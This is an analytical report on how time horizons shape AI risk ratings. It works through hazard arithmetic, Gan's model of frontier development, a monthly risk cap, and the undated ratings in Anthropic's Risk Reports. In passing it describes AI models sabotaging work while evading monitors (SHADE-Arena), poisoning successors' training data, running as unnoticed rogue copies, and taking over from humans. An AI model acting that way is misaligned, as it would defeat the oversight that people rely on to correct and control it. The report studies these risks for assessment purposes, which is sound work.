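# Choosing time horizons when assessing risks from AI systems that keep improving

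## What a time horizon is in a risk rating

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Assessors often summarize the answer as a rating, such as the word "low" or a score on a scale. Every rating has a time horizon, stated or not, which is the future period in which harm must occur to count. Because the abilities of AI systems can change within months, the meaning of a rating can depend on its horizon.

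In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company attributed the change to a run of recent cybersecurity incidents. If "low" covers the three to six months until the company's next risk report, it is mostly a claim about models that already exist. Over ten years, it would be a claim about models that nobody has trained yet, so a reader could consistently accept the first claim and reject the second.

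A risk rating can also be unclear about when the damage has to arrive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, describes the danger as sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", but sets no date for "later". A reader can't tell from a "low" rating whether the assessors counted a case where a model quietly corrupts some safety research this year and the catastrophe comes in 2040.

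### Consequences, uncertainty and the usual rating

The Society for Risk Analysis glossary (2018) gives seven qualitative definitions of risk because earlier attempts to agree on a single set of definitions had failed. One defines risk as the consequences of an activity and their uncertainties, which cover both whether anything happens and how bad it would be. A textbook chapter, *What is risk?*, includes time in the same idea by describing the activity as running "for a specified period of time".

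Most ratings used in practice are narrower and combine likelihood with impact, often by multiplying the two. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking harms from AI, defines AI risk as the probability that a system errs, malfunctions or is compromised by an attacker, times the expected impact. The 2014 glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reproduced by Switzerland's National Centre for Climate Services, first defines risk in terms of uncertain consequences, then adds that it is often represented as probability times impact. The Society for Risk Analysis treats the combination of probability and severity as one metric among several, and insists that no metric is the risk itself.

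Some of the Society's metrics include a time period in their units, such as the expected number of deaths per year or per 100 million hours of exposure. A box marked "unlikely but severe" has no such unit, and it is easy to forget that it needs one. The risk lexicon of the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) ties the probability of harm to "the expected duration of a hazard" and gives an example scale on which anything above 50% is "very high". Whether a probability exceeds 50% depends on how long the hazard lasts.

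In a likelihood-and-impact rating, the likelihood depends on how long one watches for the event, and the impact depends on how long one counts the event's effects afterwards.

### The activity period and the consequence window

*The role of time in risk and risk analysis* (Logan, Aven and colleagues, 2021) made this distinction explicit. Risk analysts had long asked three questions: what can go wrong, what are the consequences, and how likely is it? In 2009 Yacov Haimes proposed a fourth, "over what time frame?" Logan and colleagues point out that Haimes's question covers only one of two time choices.

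The activity period is the span during which the assessor watches an activity for harmful events. Logan and colleagues write it as τ (tau). The consequence window is how long after an event its consequences still count, and they write it as η (eta). With α for the activity, C for the consequences and U for the uncertainty, their notation is

$$\text{Risk} = (C, U)_{\alpha_\tau,\ \eta}$$

This notation expresses risk as a pair, consequences and uncertainty, which is undefined until someone fixes both subscripts. It is not a formula for computing anything. To describe how large the risk is, the assessor uses a triplet with the same subscripts, (C′, Q, K), where C′ is the particular consequences under study, Q is a measure of uncertainty such as a probability, and K is the knowledge on which both are based.

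Neither span has to be a round number of years. For a person's health, the activity period might be the rest of that person's life, whose length is unknown. For a process plant, it might run for a fixed time T or until the first major accident, at time Tₑ, whichever comes first: τ = min{T, Tₑ}. That form suits AI rather well if we replace the accident with the arrival of a much stronger model. The rating would then have an expiry condition, an observable change after which it no longer holds.

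The consequence window is easier to misuse. With an activity period of ten years, four of Logan and colleagues' options work out as follows, where t is the time of the event.

| How the assessor sets the consequence window | Event at the end of year 2 | Event at the end of year 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effects only (η = 0) | none | none |
| Five years after each event (η = 5) | 5 years | 5 years |
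| Until the activity period ends (η = τ − t) | 8 years | 1 year |
| Until five years after it ends (η = τ − t + 5) | 13 years | 6 years |

The third rule counts the same disaster's consequences for eight years if it happens early and for one year if it happens late. Logan and colleagues ask whether the analysis should leave out the consequences of a disaster that happens moments before the period ends. An assessor who cuts everything off at a single end date leaves them out, probably without meaning to.

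The worked example is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. Excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected from previous years, stood at 534 one month after the storm and 1,654 after six months. The count kept rising because failed infrastructure and unsafe water went on killing people for months after the immediate deaths from falling trees and floods.

Logan and colleagues then measure the risk to the Caribbean from similar hurricanes as expected deaths, the sum of each possible death toll times its probability. A longer activity period raises this figure because it allows more time for another such storm to occur. Extending the consequence window from one month to six doesn't change the probability of a hurricane, but it multiplies the expected deaths by about 3.1, whichever activity period is used. The storm's death toll is disputed, and Logan and colleagues leave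 that uncertainty out to keep the example clear, so the factor of 3.1 is not very reliable. However, the argument requires only that many people died of the storm after the first month.

A medical example in the same paper shows how badly a short window can mislead. Logan and colleagues adapt a curve on which 22 days of exposure to crystalline silica leads to lung cancer in half of the exposed population, but the curve doesn't specify how soon the cancers develop. To illustrate the effect of specifying a time, they make up a toxin for which 14 days of exposure leads to cancer in 25% of people within one year, 30% within five years and 95% within ten. Somebody who checked after one year and again after five would see only a small increase and might reasonably conclude that most of the cancers had already appeared.

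### Two more choices when the AI keeps improving

Logan and colleagues treat updating an analysis with new information as routine and set it aside. That seems fair for hurricanes and toxins. AI is a harder case because the system being assessed changes along with the information about it.

An engineer who assesses a bridge for the next ten years can assume it will remain roughly the same bridge, even as steel corrodes and traffic grows. Over the same period, an AI service may keep its name while running on several successive models that can do new things. Axios reports that in the first eight months of 2026, Anthropic went from a model called Opus 4.6 to the markedly stronger Mythos, and then to an unreleased "Model 2" that brought a further noticeable improvement on many internal tasks. In Logan and colleagues' notation, α changes during τ, so the assessor must make two more choices.

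One of the dates in a risk rating is the as-of date. The assessment describes the models, safeguards and knowledge that existed on that date. Anthropic calls it the coverage date, and its policy sets it no more than 30 days before a risk report is published. For the August 2026 report, it was July 15. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, remarks in his commentary on that report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

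Outside review takes longer still. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed that catastrophic risks "from July 15th models were low", though it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared 113 days after the date it assessed, and METR was careful not to apply its conclusion to whatever models Anthropic was running by then.

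The other is the capability assumption, which is what the assessment supposes about how able AI systems will be during the activity period. The simplest assumption is that nothing improves. Few people would defend that for a ten-year period, yet an assessor who tests today's model and then writes "over the next decade" has made it. The alternatives are to project a trend forward or to name a stronger system and ask what it could do. Both are difficult. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", which would make smooth projections unreliable. Current capability is also hard to measure. According to Axios, the company was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability.

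Frequent reassessment shortens the period for which the capability assumption has to hold, but does not remove the assumption. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends regular review because risk situations change as capabilities advance, applications become more deeply embedded and evidence accumulates. Each review moves the as-of date forward, but people rely on the resulting rating until the next review, and that rating depends on some view of what will be running in the meantime. Review also does little for a decision that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to copy.

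### Slow harms, future abilities and deep uncertainty

The four choices matter most for harms that a snapshot of today's system tends to miss.

Accumulating harm comes from many small effects, and no single event marks it. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a study of emotional harms from language models, gives the example of a chatbot that, over a long period of use, may shift a person's opinions and emotional judgement without the person noticing. This can happen even if no single reply is wrong or harmful. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating such harms because safety work looks at vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. It warns in particular against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. It also cautions against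 assuming that any change in a user is harmful. People often seek advice to change their minds, and studies of AI companions have found that, across a week, people felt momentarily less lonely after using them, so an assessor has to specify the bad outcome before looking for it.

This kind of harm is also hard to express in the notation, because a consequence window starts at an event and here there is none. In their silica example, Logan and colleagues treat the completed exposure, a given number of days, as the event. An assessor could do the same with a year of daily chatbot use.

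Scoring rules can rank slow harm lower even when an assessor remembers to include it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's formula, in which risk is frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability). Permanent harm scores higher because of its duration, but gradual harm scores lower than sudden harm, other things equal. One argument for this is that gradual harm leaves more time to react, but that holds only if somebody is measuring the harm.

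Capability-dependent harm is negligible until AI systems can do something they cannot yet do. One example is the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy. One version of that threshold is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic warns that AI able to automate AI research could make the other threats listed in the policy develop very quickly. If the assessor holds capability fixed at the as-of date, this harm stays near zero whether the activity period is one year or fifty. By contrast, today's models may already be capable of causing slow opinion change, but the assessor needs a longer period to capture it.

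Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Uncertainty about whether a hurricane will strike is milder, because a long record of storms gives analysts a common starting point. The date when AI will be able to take over programmers' work is a fair example of deep uncertainty. In a January 2026 note, a METR researcher observed that one forecasting model's estimate of that date ranged from 2028 to 2050 depending on a single parameter, for which there was little data. An assessment with a ten-year activity period would include the change if it came in 2028 but not if it came in 2050.

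METR also uses "time horizon" for a measure of AI ability, which is how long a task takes a human when a model succeeds at tasks of that length in half of attempts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that this measure comes from fitting a curve of success against task length. It is different from a risk horizon, since a model that scores about five hours, as Claude Opus 4.5 did, may pose risks over any period.

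## How the horizon changes the size and order of risks

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a harmful event happens, given that it has not happened yet. It determines how quickly the probability of the event rises as the activity period gets longer. Treating this rate as constant from year to year is fairly reasonable for hurricanes. For AI systems that keep improving, the rate may increase over time, in which case the risk over ten years can be several hundred times the risk over one year.

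### From a yearly chance to a chance over many years

Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t, and N(t) the probability that the event has not happened by then. During a very short interval dt, the event happens in a fraction h(t)dt of the cases where it has not happened already. N therefore shrinks according to

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = -h(t)\,N(t), \qquad N(0) = 1.$$

The solution is an exponential. If H(T) is the hazard summed over an activity period of length T, the probability of the event is

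$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-H(T)}, \qquad H(T) = \int_0^T h(t)\,dt.$$

When H is small, P is almost equal to it, so a cumulative hazard of 0.01 means a probability of just under 1%. As H grows, P falls further below it. H can exceed 1, which a probability cannot, and an H of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75%.

Engineers often call an event with a 1% chance each year a "1-in-100-year" event. Over 30 years its cumulative hazard is 0.3, and the formula gives a probability of 26%. Someone with a thirty-year mortgage on a house beside a river therefore faces about a 1 in 4 chance of a "1-in-100-year" flood during the mortgage. Over 100 years the probability rises to 63%, so even then the event is far from certain.

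### When the hazard grows

Now suppose that the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every year. The sum becomes

$$H(T) = 0.001 \times \frac{2^T - 1}{\ln 2},$$

which gives a probability of about 0.14% in one year, 4.4% in five and 77% in ten. If the hazard had stayed at 0.1%, the ten-year figure would be 1%. Half of the ten-year cumulative hazard falls in the tenth year alone, so an assessor who stopped at nine years would report 52%.

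A hazard need not grow like this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a model of economic growth under advanced AI, includes more than one version of an extinction hazard that rises as the economy grows. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by only a fixed amount each year when consumption grows exponentially. In another, it approaches an upper limit. The table below applies simple versions of these growth patterns to the same starting hazard of 0.1% a year.

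| How the hazard changes | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% a year | 0.10% | 0.50% | 1.0% |
| Rises by 0.1 percentage points each year | 0.15% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Doubles each year up to 1%, then stays there | 0.14% | 2.9% | 7.7% |
| Doubles each year without limit | 0.14% | 4.4% | 77% |

After one year, the three growing hazards are practically indistinguishable. An assessor could not realistically gather enough experience in that year to determine which row applies, yet the ten-year risks range from 6% to 77%. The pace of doubling matters just as much. If the hazard doubled every two years instead of every year, the ten-year risk would be 8.6%.

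This is why assessors need to choose the capability assumption carefully in a long-period rating. An assessor who wrongly assumes a constant hazard is off by a few hundredths of a percentage point over one year, but over ten years could estimate a 77% risk as 1%.

### Three harms whose order changes

The horizon can also change which risk ranks highest. Suppose an assessor ranks three hypothetical harms by expected loss (size times probability).

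Harm A is steady, as fraud committed with existing models might be, and does 10 units of damage a year. Harm B accumulates, and its total after T years is T squared units. Harm C is a single catastrophe that depends on a future capability and would do 1,000 units of damage. Its hazard is zero for the first three years and 2% a year after that.

| Expected loss | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
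| A: steady harm | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| B: accumulating harm | 1 | 25 | 400 |
| C: catastrophe | 0 | 39 | 288 |
| Order, largest first | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A |

For C, a five-year period includes two years of hazard. The cumulative hazard is 0.04, the probability that C occurs is 3.9% and the expected loss is 39. A twenty-year period includes seventeen years of hazard, which raises the probability to 28.8%.

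An assessor who looked one year ahead would spend the whole safety budget on A, the steady harm. One who looked twenty years ahead would rank B, the accumulating harm, first and A last. From a little over six years to about fourteen, C, the catastrophe, is the largest of the three. At ten years, A and B tie at 100 and C is 131. Somebody who checked only the three periods in the table would never see C ranked first. Quoting losses per year doesn't change the order at any given horizon, since it divides all three by the same number.

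The example applies no discounting, so later harm counts as much as earlier harm. It also counts the full 1,000 units even if the catastrophe happens on the last day, so the consequence window has to extend beyond the activity period. If the loss instead arrived at 100 units a year for ten years after the event, and the assessor stopped counting at the end of year five, C's expected loss at five years would fall from 39 to about 4.

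Ranking harms by expected loss is itself a choice. The most likely loss from C is zero over all three periods, so an assessor who ranked harms by their most likely outcome would always put C last. That seems a poor way to assess catastrophes, but it is a reasonable way to plan next year's fraud budget.

The date when C becomes possible is the weakest part of the calculation, because it depends on when AI acquires a particular ability. If the hazard is equally likely to begin after three years or after ten, the expected loss from C at five years halves to about 20, which puts it behind B's 25. The order goes back to A, B, C, although the assumed danger of the capability has not changed. This order is also fragile, because a hazard of 2.6% a year instead of 2% would put C back above B. At twenty years, the uncertainty reduces C's expected loss by less than a fifth, from 288 to 235, and does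 not change the order.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports a similar test on a real policy question, whether the benefits of science outweigh the dangers of the technology it makes possible. It treats those dangers as a "time of perils" that begins on a set date. Moving that date from next year to 15 years away raised the break-even level of danger by about 17%. The start date made essentially no difference when the danger rates came from superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. A start date matters most when the horizon ends between the dates in dispute, as the five-year horizon does for C.

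### State hazard and step hazard

So far, this report has expressed every hazard as a chance per year. That unit doesn't fit some dangers, because they come from doing something new rather than from the passing of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Binder notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). State risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example. Step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls transition risk, is a spike in risk during or just after a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI.

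Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without surgery carries a small risk of death, and these risks add up. The operation carries a much larger risk all at once, but waiting may bring a better surgeon. In Binder's model of this trade-off, the best time to operate is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate. If the background hazard is 1% a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year would raise the chance of a successful operation by more than 1% of its current value.

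AI development carries both state hazard and step hazard. State hazard grows with the time spent at a capability level, because a model has more chances to do harm the longer it is in use. Each gain in capability adds step hazard, because the stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows.

Using only a calendar horizon misstates step hazard. Suppose moving from today's models to a much stronger one carries a total step hazard of 0.20, and operating models along the way carries a state hazard of 0.02 a year. A fast developer gets there in one year and a slow developer in four.

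| | Fast developer | Slow developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over the first year | 20% | 7% |
| Risk by the time the stronger model exists | 20% | 24% |

On a one-year rating, the slow developer looks about three times safer. But by the time both developers have the same model, the slow one has run more total risk, because it took all the same steps and operated models for three more years. The one-year figures mostly reflect how much capability each developer gains in a year. An assessor therefore has to specify both the length of the period and how much capability the developer gains during it. The example leaves out anything the slow developer might learn about safety in the extra three years, which is the main argument for going slowly.

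Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a general condition for when speed matters. Let A be the level of technology and Ȧ the speed at which it rises. If the hazard per unit of time is proportional to Ȧ raised to some power ζ, the hazard summed over all the technology levels that are ever reached is

$$X = \int \bar\delta\, A^{\alpha}\, \dot{A}^{\,\zeta - 1}\, dA.$$

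The constants δ̄ and α set how dangerous each level is. The exponent on speed is ζ − 1 because moving faster means spending less time at each level. With safety policy held fixed, going faster lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, changes nothing if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. ζ is 0 for pure state hazard and 1 for step hazard that depends only on the distance travelled. A value above 1 would fit a world where several new technologies are more dangerous when introduced together than one at a time.

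Because that integral has no end date, using it can lead to the opposite conclusion from using a short horizon. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the state hazard is 0.1% a year and still rising, and civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Technology then leaps forward by ten years' worth of progress. The leap raises the risk over the following year from about 0.10% to 0.12%, but it also raises the chance of surviving indefinitely by about 0.7 percentage points, because civilization skips ten years of exposure on its way to a safer period. An assessor with a one-year horizon would therefore consider the leap harmful, while one with an unlimited horizon would welcome it.

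The favourable result depends on strong assumptions. All technologies, both dangerous and protective, have to speed up together, and in this illustration governments respond to growing wealth by choosing the best available safety policy. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A complete halt is safest if all the hazard is step hazard, but under a constant state hazard it eventually makes catastrophe inevitable.

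### Gan's model of the last stretch of AI development

The economist Li Gan has built both hazards into a model of a single AI company. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures capability F on a scale from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Its hazard rate is

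$$\lambda(t) = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\,\right] e^{-S}.$$

Here h(F) is the state hazard of operating a model of capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the speed Ḟ gives a hazard per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Increasing S reduces both hazards by the same proportion, and adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves them.

In Gan's main scenario, the company takes capability from 0 to 1 in 18 months at full speed. Capability rises slowly for about a year and then accelerates, so three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in roughly the last three months. Gan's formulas put the probability of catastrophe at about 4% after six months, 15% after twelve and 75% after eighteen. A one-year assessment made at the start would be accurate for that year but would leave out most of the risk.

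Hardly any of these inputs are measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. So do the judgements that regulation could cut the risk to 40%, that a rival country would need about a year to catch up, and that there are three frontier companies. The AI Futures Project offers its risk and speed figures "for the sake of example". Gan chose to split the full-speed hazard equally between state and step, and to put three quarters of it in the upper half of the capability range. In the scenario, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a figure Gan derived by working backwards from the 40% judgement.

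Gan says the scenario shows what those judgements imply and is not an estimate. Others put the risk lower. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of AI takeover in 2022. But that figure covers the whole period up to 2100, while the 75% covers 18 months at full speed, so the two aren't directly comparable.

In the model, slower development adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow. Gan writes in the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that which effect is larger depends on the hazards and on how productive safety research is, not on preferences. With the fitted numbers, a twelve-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous, and the knowledge gained during the pause cuts the remaining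 cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. But if safety research achieves nothing, a rule that holds back research computing for the whole period raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

Gan compares six rules for slowing or redirecting AI development, most of them set to use a year of delay. The baseline sets a horizon by assuming that the danger ends when capability reaches 1, and changing that assumption changes how the rules rank. A ceiling on monthly hazard ranks fifth in the baseline, where it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points. If state hazard continues after the last milestone, the ceiling ranks third and lowers the probability by 52 percentage points, because safety knowledge gained late then protects the whole period that follows.

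The loss from a policy also depends on the horizon. In one of Gan's plans, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats the full-speed path while putting all its spare computing power into safety. Its customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose 100% of the value of the company's services over two years and 13% over five years.

### A cap of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that limits risk itself, once regulators are ready for it. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate each company's risk over a specified future period, and the government would set a maximum. For example, companies might have to incur "less than 1% existential risk per month".

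If a company uses its full allowance of 1% a month, its cumulative hazard over a year is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. If three companies did so and their hazards added up, the yearly probability would be 30%. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The first limit is monthly and the second hourly, so comparing them requires a common unit. Spread evenly, 1% a month is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, or some 14,000 times the aviation limit. That gap is still very large, but much smaller than the ten-million-fold difference from comparing 1 in 100 directly with 1 in a billion.

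The 1% follows from the judgements that Gan borrowed and also depends on an assumed period. A total risk of 40% is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which is 0.95% per company per month when divided equally among three companies and 18 months. If regulation stretched the same development over 30 months, the figure would be 0.57%. The AI Futures Project describes 1% as an average and expects the early months to be less dangerous than later ones, so it would set the monthly maximum higher.

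A cap on monthly risk does little to limit total risk unless the number of months is also limited. Gan's cap is about 1.6% a month per company, or 4.9% for all three together. Staying at that limit for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policies Gan simulates are much safer because they stay well under the limit for most of the period. The plan that starts with a year of safety research, for example, has a total risk of 2% to 8%. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability of catastrophe directly.

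A monthly cap also requires a rule for deciding which month a catastrophe counts in, because an AI takeover would probably happen in stages. The AI Futures Project suggests early markers, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own datacentre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. By the time a late marker appeared, governments might have lost the power to intervene. If the cap were tied to late markers, several months after the decisive failure could therefore still count as compliant. A monthly cap also gives companies little reason to do safety research that would reduce risk only in later years, a weakness the AI Futures Project acknowledges.

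### Where the arithmetic becomes unreliable

The formula for P(T) is exact if the hazard is known. The hazard isn't known for new kinds of AI harm, and using a best guess can mislead even when the guess is right on average. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9% a year, averaging 5%. Over one year, using the average hazard gives a risk of 4.9%, close to the 4.8% from calculating the risk for each hazard and averaging the results. Over twenty years, using the average hazard gives 63%, but the correct answer is 44%, because there is a half chance that the twenty-year risk is only about 2%.

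Time without an accident is also evidence about the hazard. After five accident-free years, the probability that the hazard is the high one falls from 50% to 38%. This kind of inference works for a bridge or a river, but much less well for AI, because five accident-free years with weaker models provide little evidence about the risk of moving to a stronger one.

The risk in one year can also depend on what happened in earlier years. Suppose an assessor puts the risk of an AI system at 1% for the coming year because there is a 1% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cause a disaster within the year. One quiet year rules out the flaw, so the thirty-year risk is still 1%. Reusing the first year's figure thirty times would wrongly give 26%. The formula still works if the hazard for each later year is the hazard given that nothing has gone wrong so far. Quiet years can also increase the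 hazard. If they persuade a company to give its models more freedom, each quiet year makes the next one more dangerous.

The same problem affects sums across companies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated when essential institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure. If three companies each have a 1% chance of failure a month, the chance that at least one fails in a given month is between 1%, if they always fail together, and 3%, if their failures never coincide.

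Safeguards are the largest unknown, because they may improve as capability does. In the earlier example, the hazard starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. If better safeguards remove a fifth of the hazard each year, the ten-year risk falls from 77% to 21%. Removing two fifths lowers it to 2.8%, and removing half holds the hazard constant, for a ten-year risk of 1%. The result depends on the difference between how fast capability raises the hazard and how fast safeguards reduce it, and nobody has measured either rate. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same problem as a gap between capability and control, and they decline to put a probability on it. They add that a widening gap does not by itself prove control inadequate, since existing safeguards may be stronger than necessary, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

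Gan tests what happens if safety research is only half as productive as the fitted value. The monthly ceiling then slows the company so much that the probability of catastrophe rises by 6.6 percentage points, because a lower hazard held for many more months can add up to a higher total risk. That comparison rescales the underlying hazards to keep the full-speed risk at 75%. Without rescaling, weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1%. Whether the ceiling helps therefore depends on whether the model rescales the hazards.

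The risk also depends on whether safeguards improve with time or with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case where protective measures shrink the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², whatever happens to technology, while technology raises it in proportion to (1 + t) to some power. With a starting hazard of 0.1% a year and a power of 0.5, the risk is 0.14% over ten years and 0.2% over all time. With faster technology and a power of 1.5, the risk is 0.46% over ten years, and catastrophe is certain over all time. An assessor with a ten-year horizon would therefore find both risks small, while one with an unlimited horizon would find the faster path far more dangerous, although catastrophe on that path would take about 120,000 years to become more likely than not.

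## How AI companies and model regulation treat time

An assessor needs to know the length of the activity period to turn a hazard rate into a probability, but AI companies seldom state it in their published ratings. Anthropic's ratings are a good test case because the company specifies a precise as-of date, publishes new ratings about twice a year and has already corrected an earlier rating.

### Ratings with no end date

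Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026). It requires a new Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include the threats considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place on the coverage date, the risk that remains after those safeguards, and plans for monitoring and reducing the risks "over time". The required contents don't include the period over which the remaining risk applies.

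The February 2026 report, the first under this policy, gives four summary risk ratings without stating what time period they cover. It rates the risk as "very low but not negligible" both for sabotage by AI models and for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rates the risk as "low", with substantial uncertainty, for help with novel ones, and as "very low" for automated research.

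The rating for automated research is hard to interpret without a time period. Anthropic writes that AI might automate most or all of the work of research in key fields "in the next few years", and that this is probably the threat most likely to transform the world. Yet it rates the risk as very low, because Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model in February, was not close to doing that work. Both statements can be true if the rating covers a few months, but they would be hard to reconcile if it covers three years.

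That part of the report does include one forward-looking time horizon, in a staff survey. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether they saw a greater than 50% chance that better tools would make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None did. But the question covered only improvements to the tools around the model, so the answers are of little use for predicting what a successor might do three months later.

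The August report is more explicit about its scope. Mowshowitz notes that its misalignment section covers only present models, including how they could make later ones misaligned. He would have liked it to assess the risk from future models too, but mostly forgives the omission because the report is already 186 pages long.

So the activity period is roughly the time until the next report, while the consequence window has no end. The February report has the same structure, and in it Anthropic sometimes rates a risk lower because of safeguards that may exist later. One threat is that Opus 4.6 might poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic counts the harm those successors might do, but also counts, as a weak mitigating factor, the stronger audits it expects to have by then. For the threat of a rogue copy running unnoticed for a long time, it gives some weight to safeguards that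 nobody has planned yet. This may well be right, but if Anthropic considers future safeguards in a rating, it should consider future capabilities too.

### Horizons measured in capability

The February report does give its sabotage rating an end, though not a date. Anthropic lists thirteen claims on which the rating depends, with examples of events that would undermine each claim unless new evidence supported it. These are expiry conditions. They include the following:

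- A new model improves on Opus 4.6's reasoning by at least as much as the best models improved in three months of early 2025.
- A new model has at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the previous model in significant use, or its initial training brings gains equal to a fivefold increase in computing power.
- A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing.
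- Anthropic deploys a new model in a setting where sabotage is possible and fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does.
- A major government relies on a language model so heavily that the model could influence high-stakes decisions.

The reasoning and computing conditions are horizons measured in capability, so their length in months depends on how fast AI improves. Under the reasoning condition, the rating lasts three months at the early 2025 rate of progress. If progress were twice as fast, it would last six weeks.

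The same conversion works for computing power. Anthropic's policy gives an example of ordinary progress where more hardware and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by nine each year. A fivefold gain would then take ln 5 / ln 9 = 0.73 years, or nearly nine months. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold for much stronger safeguards if AI research by AI is a plausible cause. At that pace, effective computing power would grow 81-fold in a year, and a fivefold gain would take a little over four months. A horizon defined by a capability gain therefore shortens automatically when progress speeds up, unlike a fixed date.

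Small gains add up under the reasoning condition because it compares every new model with Opus 4.6. The computing condition instead compares a new model with the previous one that the report covers. If each model that passes becomes the new baseline, computing power could double four times, a 16-fold increase, without ever meeting the fivefold condition.

The February report covered Anthropic's strongest model for only a short time. On April 7, six weeks after the policy that created Risk Reports took effect, the company published a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic rated the risk as still "very low", but higher than before. The February rating could still hold for Opus 4.6, but readers needed the April update to learn about the newest model.

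An expiry condition also has to be measurable, and Anthropic has had trouble with this before. An earlier version of its policy used a sixfold "scaling buffer", intended to ensure that tests gave a warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review of the policy, reproduced in a version history (Anthropic, 2026), that it could not confidently predict such buffers with its techniques and had relied on rough predictions. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, similarly aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (the later stage of training).

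Another reason the condition about governments is hard to monitor is that Anthropic has limited visibility into how governments use its models, as it says in the February report. A government could come to depend heavily on a model without the company finding out.

The company also decides whether a condition has been met, and can rewrite its rules. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, any leading developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but falls just short of a threshold. If he is right, these conditions are better evidence of a company's concerns than of its future actions.

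### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's misalignment rating rose in August. AI may have become more dangerous since February, but a rating can also rise for other reasons, and the August report contains examples of several.

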